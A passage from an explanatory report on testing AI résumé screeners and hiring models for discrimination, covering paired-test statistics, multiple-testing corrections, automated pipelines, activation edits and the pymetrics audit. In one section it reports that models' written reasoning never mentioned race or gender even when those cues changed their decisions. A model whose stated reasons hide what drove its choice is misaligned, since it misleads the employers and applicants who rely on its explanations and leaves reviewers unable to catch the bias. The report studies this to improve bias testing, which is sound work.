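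The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which they often aren't. A tester might create 4,000 pairs by putting 40 pairs of names on each of 100 résumés. If a résumé is near the cut-off, many of its pairs may favor the same group. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the results of pairs from the same résumé raises the variance by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, so the 4,000 pairs provide only as much information as about 1,360 independent ones. The McNemar statistic would fall from 11.4 to about 3.9, which is barely significant. Using more résumés and fewer names per résumé reduces the problem.

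Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job posting, so they repeatedly drew random samples of whole postings and recalculated the gap each time. This gives a confidence interval that accounts for the clustering of pairs within postings. Repeated runs of one pair also need to be kept together when sampling, because 20 runs of the same pair are not equivalent to 20 separate pairs.

A small test can easily pass a biased model. Suppose the tester had run only 400 pairs, of which 13 favoured men and 8 favoured women. The gap is still 1.25 points, but the statistic is only 0.76. The confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 3.5 points, so the result doesn't show bias but can't rule out a large gap in favour of men.

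A better rule is to pass a model only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the limit set in advance. If the limit is one percentage point in either direction and 5% of pairs are discordant, a model with no gap needs about 5,300 pairs for an 80% chance of passing. This rule gives developers a reason to run large tests, whereas under a "pass unless significant" rule, a biased model is more likely to pass a small test.

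### Testing many groups

A tester who checks many groups will probably get some false alarms. With 14 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, even if the model has no bias. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so they required p below 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036, and two apparent racial gaps were no longer significant.

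The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / m, the second with 2 × 0.05 / m and so on, where m is the number of comparisons. It then flags every result up to the last one at or below its limit. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Bonferroni sets a limit of 0.01 for all five and flags only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three. On average, no more than 5% of the results it flags should be false alarms. Kline and colleagues used a related method to flag 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected at least 22 of those flags to be correct.

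Both corrections make it easier for a biased model to pass. In a safety check, missing a bias that loses applicants interviews is worse than raising a false alarm that takes some extra investigation. A developer can therefore investigate every uncorrected warning and save the corrections for published claims. The developer can also compensate for a correction by running more pairs. With ten groups and a Bonferroni correction, the number of pairs needed rises from 3,900 to about 6,700 for each group.

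### An automated pipeline

Companies that frequently update their models can't write thousands of résumés by hand each time. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, August 2026) describes a pipeline at the staffing company ManpowerGroup that uses language models to write them. One language model writes résumés without names or other personal details, some that match the job and some that don't. It then writes variants that add personal details but keep the same qualifications. An embedding model ranks the résumés against the job description, and software reports a verdict of pass, investigate or fail on each measure.

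Their example covered five jobs, with 100 base résumés per job and nine variants of each:

| Measure | Required to pass | Range for the nine variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change in score | 0.02 or less | 0.001–0.007 |
| Average change in rank, divided by shortlist size | 0.50 or less | 0.43–0.53 |
| Candidates who enter or leave the top ten | 5% or less | 1.6–3.2% |
| Share of the original top ten who stay in it | 0.80 or more | 0.84–0.92 |
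| That share divided by the neutral version's share ("impact ratio") | 0.80 or more | 0.84–0.92 |
| Share of matching candidates in the top 15 | 0.80 or more | 0.82–0.88 |
| How near the top the matching candidates rank | 0.80 or more | 0.78–0.84 |
| Change in the share of matching candidates selected | 0.10 or less | 0–0.04 |
| The same, or the change for non-matching candidates if larger | 0.10 or less | 0–0.04 |

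Including the neutral version, this produced 90 verdicts, of which 86 were passes, four were "investigate" and none were failures. The pipeline's good features include unqualified candidates, thresholds set in advance and a correction for multiple tests, but the clean result is much weaker evidence than it looks.

The main problem is that the pipeline ranks each variant only against other résumés of the same variant. Suppose the model deducted 0.015 from the score of every applicant with a disability. Their ranking would stay the same, so every rank-based measure would be perfect, and the score change would be within the 0.02 limit. In a real pool, where they compete with everyone else, the same deduction could keep many of them from getting an interview.

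This design also prevents McNemar's test from ever detecting bias. Every variant's top ten has exactly ten places, so another candidate must enter for each one who leaves, and the two counts of discordant pairs are always equal. The "impact ratio" has a similar flaw because it measures how many of the same people stay on the list, while the actual selection rate is ten in a hundred for every variant. Ranking each variant among the same neutral résumés would fix both problems.

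Yashwant and colleagues describe the method as changing one characteristic at a time, but each variant in their example changed two to four. The only variant with a warning about changes in rank combined a female name, an older age and a disability, so readers can't tell which of them mattered. Some variants also added fluency in English, a qualification that could offset a penalty for another characteristic.

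The overall risk score is the total number of points, three for each failure and one for each "investigate", divided by the maximum possible. The example scored 4 / 270, or 1.5%, and anything below 15% counts as low risk. If one group failed all nine measures and everyone else passed, the score would be 27 / 270, or 10%, which is still "low risk". An employer should therefore look at the worst result for any group, not the average. The researchers say the single run needs repeating before anyone relies on such results for legal purposes.

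### Why one model should not write and score the résumés

A language model that rewrites a whole résumé may change more than the cue. Asked for a female version, it might replace "led a team" with "supported a team". If the score falls, the tester will attribute the drop to the name when the weaker verb caused it. Using the same model to score the résumés adds another problem. Yashwant and colleagues warn that a model may prefer text in its own style, which would make it hard to separate the effect of style from the effect of the applicant's group.

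They recommend using models from different families to write and score the résumés. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much difference it makes. Their own pipeline avoids the problem by scoring with an embedding model that did not write the résumés. Using a program to replace the cue also removes most of the risk, since the tester can check that nothing else in the text has changed.

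### Recovering a hidden characteristic

Removing names and pronouns can leave other signs of an applicant's group, as in the experiments with cleaned biographies. To check a redaction, the tester can redact résumés from people whose sex or race is known and have a model predict it. Suppose the model predicts the sex of 500 men and 500 women and gets 620 right. Random guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard error of 16, so the redacted text clearly still contains information about sex. The groups should be the same size, because in a pool that is 80% male a model could be right 80% of the time by always predicting "man".

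In Keita and colleagues' check, which used unredacted résumés, the models identified white applicants as white only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered "cannot tell". A model might give that answer to avoid guessing race, even when it has picked up cues to it. The tester should therefore also ask the question without a "cannot tell" option, and train a separate classifier on the redacted text.

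The tester can identify the remaining words that reveal an applicant's group, then vary them in a new paired test to see whether the hiring model reacts to them. If "netball" indicates that an applicant is probably a woman, the matching application might list basketball instead.

### Automated search

Paired tests check only the cues and résumés that someone thought to include. Search programs generate inputs automatically and look for pairs in which changing only the protected characteristic flips the decision. An early program, Themis, generates inputs at random. Its successor Aequitas (not the fairness toolkit of the same name) samples at random until it finds some flipped decisions, then searches for more among similar inputs, according to *Fairness Testing* (2022).

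The second phase works because flipped decisions cluster around the cut-off. Suppose a model deducts two points from women and advances anyone who scores at least 70. If random inputs have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, changing the applicant's sex will flip about 2% of decisions. But if the program starts from one of those cases and makes changes that move the score by up to a point either way, the decision will also flip for about 75% of the new inputs.

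Later programs direct the search more precisely. One analyses the model's decision rules to choose which inputs to try next. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) reports that it found 3.72 times as many discriminatory cases as Themis across 12 benchmarks. Another, ADF, moves towards the cut-off using a neural network's gradients, which show how each input affects the score. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes this method, which requires access to the model's internals. Test programs can also produce impossible profiles, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of experience. *Latent Imitator* (2023) describes a method that generates more natural cases and needs only the model's outputs.

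A directed search deliberately looks for cases of discrimination, so the number it finds is a poor measure of how often the model discriminates against real applicants. Random sampling is better for estimating that rate, provided the inputs resemble the applicants. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) points out that finding no cases doesn't prove that none exist. The cases a directed search finds can still help repair a model. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that Aequitas can retrain a model to reduce the discrimination it has found. The developer should then test the new model on fresh cases.

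### Testing models that predict performance

A paired-résumé test can't examine hiring models that use scores from questionnaires or computer games, because there is no name to swap. When employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment required an assessment, the researchers filled in random answers that would pass, regardless of the applicant's group, so any bias in those assessments had no effect on the results.

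Search programs suit these models well, since the inputs are already a table of numbers, but they need a protected characteristic to change. If the model doesn't use one, the tester can change its proxies instead. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes setting the suspected proxies to a value typical of the advantaged group and scoring the person again:

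shift = s(x) − s(x′)

Here s(x) is the original score and s(x′) is the score after the change. Suppose a model computes 20 + 0.5 × memory + 0.3 × speed and advances people who score at least 70. A 55-year-old with 70 for memory and 40 for speed scores 67. If applicants under 40 average 60 for speed, replacing this applicant's speed score with that average raises the total to 73. The shift, s(x) − s(x′), is −6, and the applicant now advances. The tester can count how often the change reverses decisions for older and younger applicants to see how much the speed measure contributes to any gap between them.

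The result doesn't show whether using speed is unfair. If the job requires fast reactions, the slower applicant may be a worse candidate, so the developer also needs evidence that the measure is valid. The method also misses any proxy that the tester doesn't suspect. Barach tested it on census and criminal-justice data, not on hiring data. In the census data, the size of the shift identified flipped decisions with a score of 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing. A high score is expected because the same calculation defines what counts as a flip.

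A tester can also simulate a specific disadvantage. For example, adding 200 milliseconds to every reaction time in a thousand real game records would show how many people might lose an interview because of a slow screen reader or a mild motor impairment. This can reveal that a model is fragile, but it can't reproduce every way a disability affects how someone plays, so the developer also needs results from disabled people who have taken the assessment.

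## What adversarial tests of résumé screeners have found, and when they mislead

Early published tests of résumé-screening models found a preference for white names, while many tests of newer models find small advantages for Black and female applicants, or no gap. The models have changed, but some test designs also hide a bias or show one that doesn't exist.

### From favouring white names to favouring Black names

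Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an early large test on three embedding models that ranked résumés by their similarity to job descriptions from nine occupations. They put 80 different names on each of about 550 résumés, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. The models favoured white-associated names and put Black men at a disadvantage. They favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases, which would be 3 of the 27 combinations of model and occupation. A figure like this measures how often a test found a gap, not its size, so it isn't comparable with a difference in selection rates.

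VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, in which leading language models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

The clearest evidence of a change comes from Gao and colleagues, who gave 14 language models the same 24,024 pairs of applicants, each pairing a distinctively Black name with a distinctively white one. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, almost the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

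The results for sex followed a similar pattern. Thirteen models judged 48,048 pairs of men and women. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap. These are some of the models with results on both:

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
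| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women (not significant after correction) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align newer models with human norms first reversed the old bias and then moved some models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they included only one model from the older generation. An employer also cannot predict a model's bias from its maker. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while its larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant racial gap.

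The gap also understates how often the name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B made different decisions about the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The 3.01-point gap implies that it chose the Black applicant in about 2,180 of them and the white applicant in about 1,460. Some of these differences may be random, since the researchers scored each profile only once.

The design was consistent across models but much simpler than real screening. The models received a company name, job title, location and date, with no description of the work, and all the jobs were entry-level. They could answer only "yes" or "no", which can hide differences in scores. Gao and colleagues switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models, so they did not test how those models behave for an employer that leaves it on.

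### Averages that hide opposite gaps

A model can have no average gap and still discriminate in most of the jobs it screens for. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan demonstrated this in *Automating inequality?* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, November 2026). Their main experiment used six language models to write 35,280 résumés across 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). That is 60 résumés for each model and occupation. In the plan that Elass (2024) and colleagues registered in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, the prompt described the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender. The researchers then had models assess the applications and suggest salaries.

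The average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Carlos Carrasco Farré, an AI professor at Toulouse Business School, gives these figures in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). In the most segregated occupations, the gap in scores was about 2.7%. Where women held fewer than a tenth of the jobs, a female applicant's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. The average gap in recommended pay was 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

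Pooling results across occupations can hide such gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester runs 1,000 pairs for electricians, and the model advances only the man in 60 pairs and only the woman in 12. The gap is 4.8 percentage points and highly significant (McNemar's test gives 30.7). If 1,000 pairs for nurses have the opposite result, the pooled gap is zero, with 72 pairs favouring each sex, although the model penalises women applying as electricians and men applying as nurses.

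Testing each occupation separately takes more pairs, but the number is still practical. If a screener treats the two résumés differently in 10% of pairs, about 340 pairs per occupation give an 80% chance of detecting a 4.8-point gap. Most employers hire for far fewer than 98 occupations, and they need to test only their own.

In the Bocconi experiments, asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. Carrasco Farré says many companies rely on instructions of this kind. The experiments were in English and used the US labour market, so the results may differ in other languages or labour markets. Results also varied between models, and between résumés that stated the applicant's gender and those that only implied it through a name.

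### One model, several outputs

A hiring model may also suggest a salary or write a summary for the recruiter, and a test of its yes-or-no decisions doesn't cover those outputs. Keita and colleagues gave five models the matched résumés described in the previous section and asked them to estimate a salary for each applicant, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In the recruiter role, GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was $899 higher for men.

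These results can be consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that most newer models favour women. DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced women more often in their test, while a DeepSeek model was among the five that gave men higher salaries. A model may select women for interview slightly more often and still give them lower salaries, reflecting the pay gap in the labour market.

Part of the salary gap came from the gendered descriptions on the résumés. When Keita and colleagues kept those descriptions identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The models' job recommendations for men tilted only slightly towards management. Racial gaps were less consistent across models than the gender gap.

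*Bias in the Tails* examines résumé summaries, which a recruiter or another model might read instead of the originals. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three sentences of fact and one on how well the applicant fitted the job. When the researchers changed only the name on the résumé, sentiment varied on average by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and length by less than one word. But the wording changed more when the name changed than when the researchers repeated a request with the same name, especially towards the end of the summary. The largest changes in how the models evaluated applicants were rare and came mostly from the open models.

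In a simulation where a language model judged applicants from these summaries, the changes in wording altered decisions but did not consistently favour any group. A test that measures only the gap between groups will miss this effect. A tester can detect it by checking whether decisions differ more between name-swapped pairs than between repeated runs of the same résumé, which differ only by chance.

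### Identical CVs with different scores

Chance can matter a good deal in commercial software. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. It set up ten identical job listings for a technologist and ten candidates with identical CVs, and sent one candidate to each listing. It then sent all ten candidates to the same listing. It repeated the procedure for a legal officer.

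Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both also scored a generic CV written by ChatGPT above the human-written original, even though the generic one left out the names of the candidate's employers and university. These tests show that the scores were unreliable, but they are not evidence of discrimination because they did not compare protected groups.

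Unreliable scores make discrimination harder to detect. Suppose that scores for the same CV vary with a standard deviation of five points, and the model also deducts two points for a female name. The difference between two twins then has a variance of 5² + 5² = 50, or a standard deviation of about seven points. The woman's CV will outscore the man's about 39% of the time. A person who tries one pair could easily conclude that the model favours women. To have an 80% chance of detecting the penalty at the 5% level, a tester needs

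n = 7.85 × 50 / 2² ≈ 98 pairs

Scoring each CV several times and averaging the results reduces noise. But an applicant usually gets only one score, so the averaged test will make the system look more consistent than it is in practice.

### How a simple test can give false reassurance

Early tests suggested that developers could remove most racial and gender bias from a language model by telling it not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) repeated such tests, then added details that a real employer might include. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real IT résumés, changed the applicants' names and tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

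With a simple prompt, the anti-bias instructions kept the models' interview rates for Black and white applicants nearly equal. Karvonen and Marks then kept the same instructions but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the settings, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 for particular combinations.

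The bias always favoured Black and female applicants. Deleting the language about diversity on Meta's careers page left the gaps about the same size, which suggests that this language was not the main cause.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a model with its real job details, find no bias, and later introduce bias by asking for a shorter shortlist.

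Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for references to race or gender, and also had GPT-4o check them, but found none. They looked especially closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

These tests covered only Black and white applicants and only men and women, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description. They still give a strong reason to distrust a finding of no bias from a simplified prompt, because the same instructions failed for every model once the context changed.

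### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tested a remedy that does not rely on instructions. As a language model reads a résumé, each layer turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Information about race or gender often lies along a particular direction in these numbers. Their method finds that direction and adjusts the activations so that every applicant has the same value along it.

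They first ran the model on invented scenarios with Black-associated and white-associated names and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives the direction. They divided each number in that difference by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Call this direction u. The edit is

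v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, v·u is its position along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Suppose Black-associated names average 5 along u and white-associated names average 3, so b is 4. A résumé at 4.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 3.5 moves up by 0.5, so both end at 4. The components of v at right angles to u stay the same. The software repeats this for gender, at every layer and for every piece of text.

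Moving everyone to zero would also erase the difference but would push the activations much further from their usual values. That simpler edit left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

In four open models, the midpoint edit reduced gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 in all. It also reduced bias when the only cue was membership in the alumni network of a college such as Morehouse, which is historically Black, or Emory. This is encouraging because the researchers had found the direction using different text and more explicit cues.

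The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general ability, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU does not measure how well a model picks good employees, so an employer would still need to check validity.

Even a successful edit needs a paired test afterwards, because a remaining gap of 2.5 points would be larger than the racial gap Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so an employer that rents a closed model must rely on the provider to apply it. Each characteristic needs its own direction in those activations, and Karvonen and Marks did not test age or disability.

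### How a forced choice can raise a false alarm

A test can also exaggerate bias. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in an "additional information" section, which could suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models then compared pairs of résumés.

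When the prompt required the models to choose a winner from each pair, the ratio of selection rates against Anglo applicants was 0.39. One group won about 72% of the time and the other 28%, which looks like severe discrimination. But when the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs as ties, and the disparity disappeared.

Suppose a model rates both résumés equally in 96 of 100 pairs, the Anglo résumé higher in three and the other higher in one. The real gap is two percentage points. If the model has to choose one résumé from every pair, it might break the 96 ties by picking whichever is slightly longer. If that is the Anglo one in 70 of the 96, the final count is 73 to 27. The resulting ratio of 0.37 is well below the four-fifths threshold, mostly because of a trivial difference in length.

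In Chen and Xiao's experiment, models that had to choose a résumé usually picked the one they saw first. The researchers also compared each version with a résumé that had no additional section. When the models had to choose, versions suggesting an ethnic background won 59% to 63% of these comparisons, and neutral versions won 65%. The lowest rate for any background was therefore about 0.93 times the highest, a much smaller disparity than a ratio of 0.39.

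Other studies, including the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, have found the same sensitivity to order. A good test design can cancel it out. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a male name and one with a female name, and repeated each pair with the names swapped. If the CVs stay in the same order, a model that always picks the first will choose a man once and a woman once. All 22 models still favoured women, so position alone can't explain the result.

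But a forced choice doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A model that gives a man and a woman the same score and always settles the tie in the woman's favour will look as biased as one that scores her 20 points higher. If the employer instead advanced everyone above a cut-off, the first model would give both applicants the same result, while the second could advance only the woman.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is fair if the employer scores applicants one at a time. But if the employer's software makes a model choose between two applicants, the choices affect real people, whatever causes them. The tester should then use forced choices too, but also run a version that allows ties to see how much of the gap comes from making the model break them.

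### What remains in a redacted résumé

Chen and Xiao's résumés had no names and listed English as the only language. Earlier work had suggested that declared languages were the main clue to ethnicity in anonymised résumés, so the researchers wanted to know what the rest of the text revealed. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five backgrounds.

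The 76% depends on how obvious the clues are, so it is not an estimate for real résumés. A third of the versions with clues had explicit ones, and the models identified all of those correctly. With the subtlest clues, the success rate ranged from 9% for one model to 69% for another. A redaction tool that passes a test with one model may therefore fail with a stronger one.

Writing style can also reveal gender. Bot Mutiny reports that in the Bocconi experiment, a classifier identified the intended gender of machine-written résumés with 81% accuracy after the researchers removed direct references to gender. When a machine writes the résumé, the applicant may not have written any of the words that reveal gender.

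Yet a model can detect someone's background without using it. When Chen and Xiao asked for a suitability score out of 100, any common effect of ethnicity was smaller than 0.13 points. If 2% of applicants fall within each point around the cut-off, a 0.13-point penalty would change the decision for about one applicant in 400. Their test of yes-or-no decisions is less reassuring, because every base résumé met all the mandatory requirements and most of the models advanced everyone, so the test could not reveal a bias in those models.

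In Karvonen and Marks's results for college networks, by contrast, clues in anonymised résumés did change interview decisions. Redaction removes the most direct cues and takes little effort, but an employer can't assume that it has made the decisions neutral, or that every remaining clue will affect them.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because, as the earlier example of cut-offs showed, the measured gap depends on the share of applicants whom a model advances. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve, and a name from group B adds a fifth of a standard deviation. That preference can look negligible or serious:

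| Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Gap in points | Impact ratio for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 14.0% | 4.0 | 0.72 |

The gap in percentage points is largest when half of group A passes, but the impact ratio is worst when few pass, so the choice of measure can change which setting looks most biased. A preference is hard to detect when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails. Karvonen and Marks had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older model in their strict setting because it rejected almost all the candidates.

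The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. Keita and colleagues review an experiment in which models wrote emails announcing hiring decisions, and acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. Results from a study that uses only one prompt may therefore reflect its wording as much as the model.

The mix of jobs tested also affects the results, as the Bocconi study showed. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, the journal version of Rozado's study, reviews an earlier test of ChatGPT's ratings that found gender bias in jobs unusual for the applicant's gender. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one tests mostly secretarial jobs and the other mostly mechanic jobs.

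Some differences in the results come from the models themselves rather than from test design. Gao and colleagues held the prompt, jobs and applicants constant, and the models still differed in the direction of their bias. The size of each gap is less certain, because a different prompt or cut-off would probably change it.

### Design faults to check for

Before relying on a published test, an employer should compare its design with the way the employer will use the model:

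| Fault | How it can mislead | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly everyone passes or fails | Hides a preference | Selection rates, borderline résumés and the employer's real cut-off |
| The model must pick one of two | Turns ties into an apparent bias | Both orders, and a version that allows ties |
| One average for all jobs | Cancels opposite gaps | Separate results for each occupation |
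| A bare prompt | Misses bias that appears in use | The real job description, company details and shortlist size |
| One run per résumé | Mixes chance with the effect of the name | Repeated runs with the same name |
| Several cues changed together | Blames the name for other wording | Results for each cue on its own |
| Only decisions tested | Misses gaps in pay estimates or summaries | Every output that a recruiter will see |
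| A different model version | Describes a model the employer won't use | The exact version and whether reasoning was on |

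## How a debiased hiring tool treated real applicants

Most of the evidence so far comes from invented résumés, simulations and old records. Much less is public about what happens when employers screen real applicants with models that a vendor has adjusted to avoid adverse impact. The fullest record concerns pymetrics, the vendor that scored applicants on computer games. It paid for an outside audit of its development process in 2020 and later gave independent researchers the results of about four million applications.

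### How pymetrics built and checked a model

Applicants played at least twelve short games, adapted from psychology experiments, that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The games had no winners or losers, and the software turned the way each person played into numerical features (64 in the version the auditors saw).

At least 50 of the client's successful employees in each job also played the games. A classifier then learned to tell them apart from a random sample of people in pymetrics' database. An applicant's score therefore measured how much they played like those employees, rather than how well they would do the job.

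*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a third set of people, the test group, which typically contained more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each protected group. The software searched for a combination of features that predicted well and kept the impact ratio in the test group above 0.8. The finished model had to pass the four-fifths rule both when it recommended the top half of people and when it recommended the top 30%. If no version passed, the client could choose different employees as examples. If that failed too, pymetrics abandoned the model.

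This method constrains the model instead of balancing the training data. Only the test group had equal numbers. Balancing the employees' records would have required data on their sex and race, which employers may be unwilling to disclose.

According to Raghavan and colleagues, the company's website stated in 2019 that its assessment "does not show bias against women or minority respondents". The company's patent reports no statistically significant differences in final scores by age, sex or race, according to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019). Those comparisons used data from several customers, so they are weak evidence about any one job. The company also released its testing software, audit-AI, for anyone to use.

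### What the outside audit covered

Researchers at Northeastern University carried out the audit in summer 2020. Pymetrics funded it through a grant to the university and paid in full before seeing the findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper, though they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

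The auditors read the code for a blank template and seven completed projects, and had the full data for one of the seven. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for men, women and five racial or ethnic categories, and that the models did not use sex or race as inputs.

They also ran an adversarial test of the development process. Posing as a dishonest client, they supplied doctored employee data, for example with too many white men. The software either found a model that met the four-fifths rule or found none, and they never got a biased model past the check.

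Nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from releasing an unchecked model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

Missing data was also a concern, because Black players had more gaps in their game results than other groups. The software filled each gap with the median value for all players. The longer report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, compares this with six other methods. The median was the least accurate of the seven, but the choice of method did not change whether the model passed the four-fifths rule. The model passed at every cut-off up to one that selected only the top 20%.

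The audit's scope was narrow. Wilson and colleagues agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not test for age bias, study whether the games predict job performance, or check models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients. They also did not examine the company's annual checks on real applicants, and they could not verify that the test group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. The audit is good evidence that pymetrics ran the test it claimed to run, but it cannot show that the models would also pass among real applicants.

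### Results for 4.2 million applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that employers used the models to assess. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The models scored each application between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 42% of applications were not recommended. The researchers treated these as rejections because each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to read the ones that the model did not recommend.

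A position counted as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of positions tested. The analysis excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
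| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions analysed | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Every group comfortably passes the four-fifths rule when the results are pooled across positions. When each position is tested separately, more than a tenth show adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received over a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Without the correction for multiple tests, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants and 8.5% against Asian applicants.

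The failures were large. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions. If the models had recommended these at the same rate as applications from the most selected group, 11,513 more would have succeeded, an average gap of 29 percentage points. A gap that size would mean an impact ratio of only 0.71 even if the models had recommended everyone in the most selected group.

After correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Adverse impact by sex was much less common, affecting women at 17 positions (1.75%) and men at one.

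Measured adverse impact was greater when applicants were grouped by both sex and race, a kind of comparison the audit had excluded. Of the applications from Black women, 43.8% went to positions that showed adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. Splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise that highest rate.

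### How pooling hid the disparities

Opposite gaps can cancel out when positions are pooled, as they did across occupations in the Bocconi experiments. If a tool selects 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one position, and does the reverse for another with the same number and mix of applicants, the pooled ratio is 1.00 even though the ratio for each position is 0.67.

Pooling can also hide a disparity when no position favours Black applicants, if the groups apply for different jobs:

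| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse job | 400 of 500 (80%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 1.00 |
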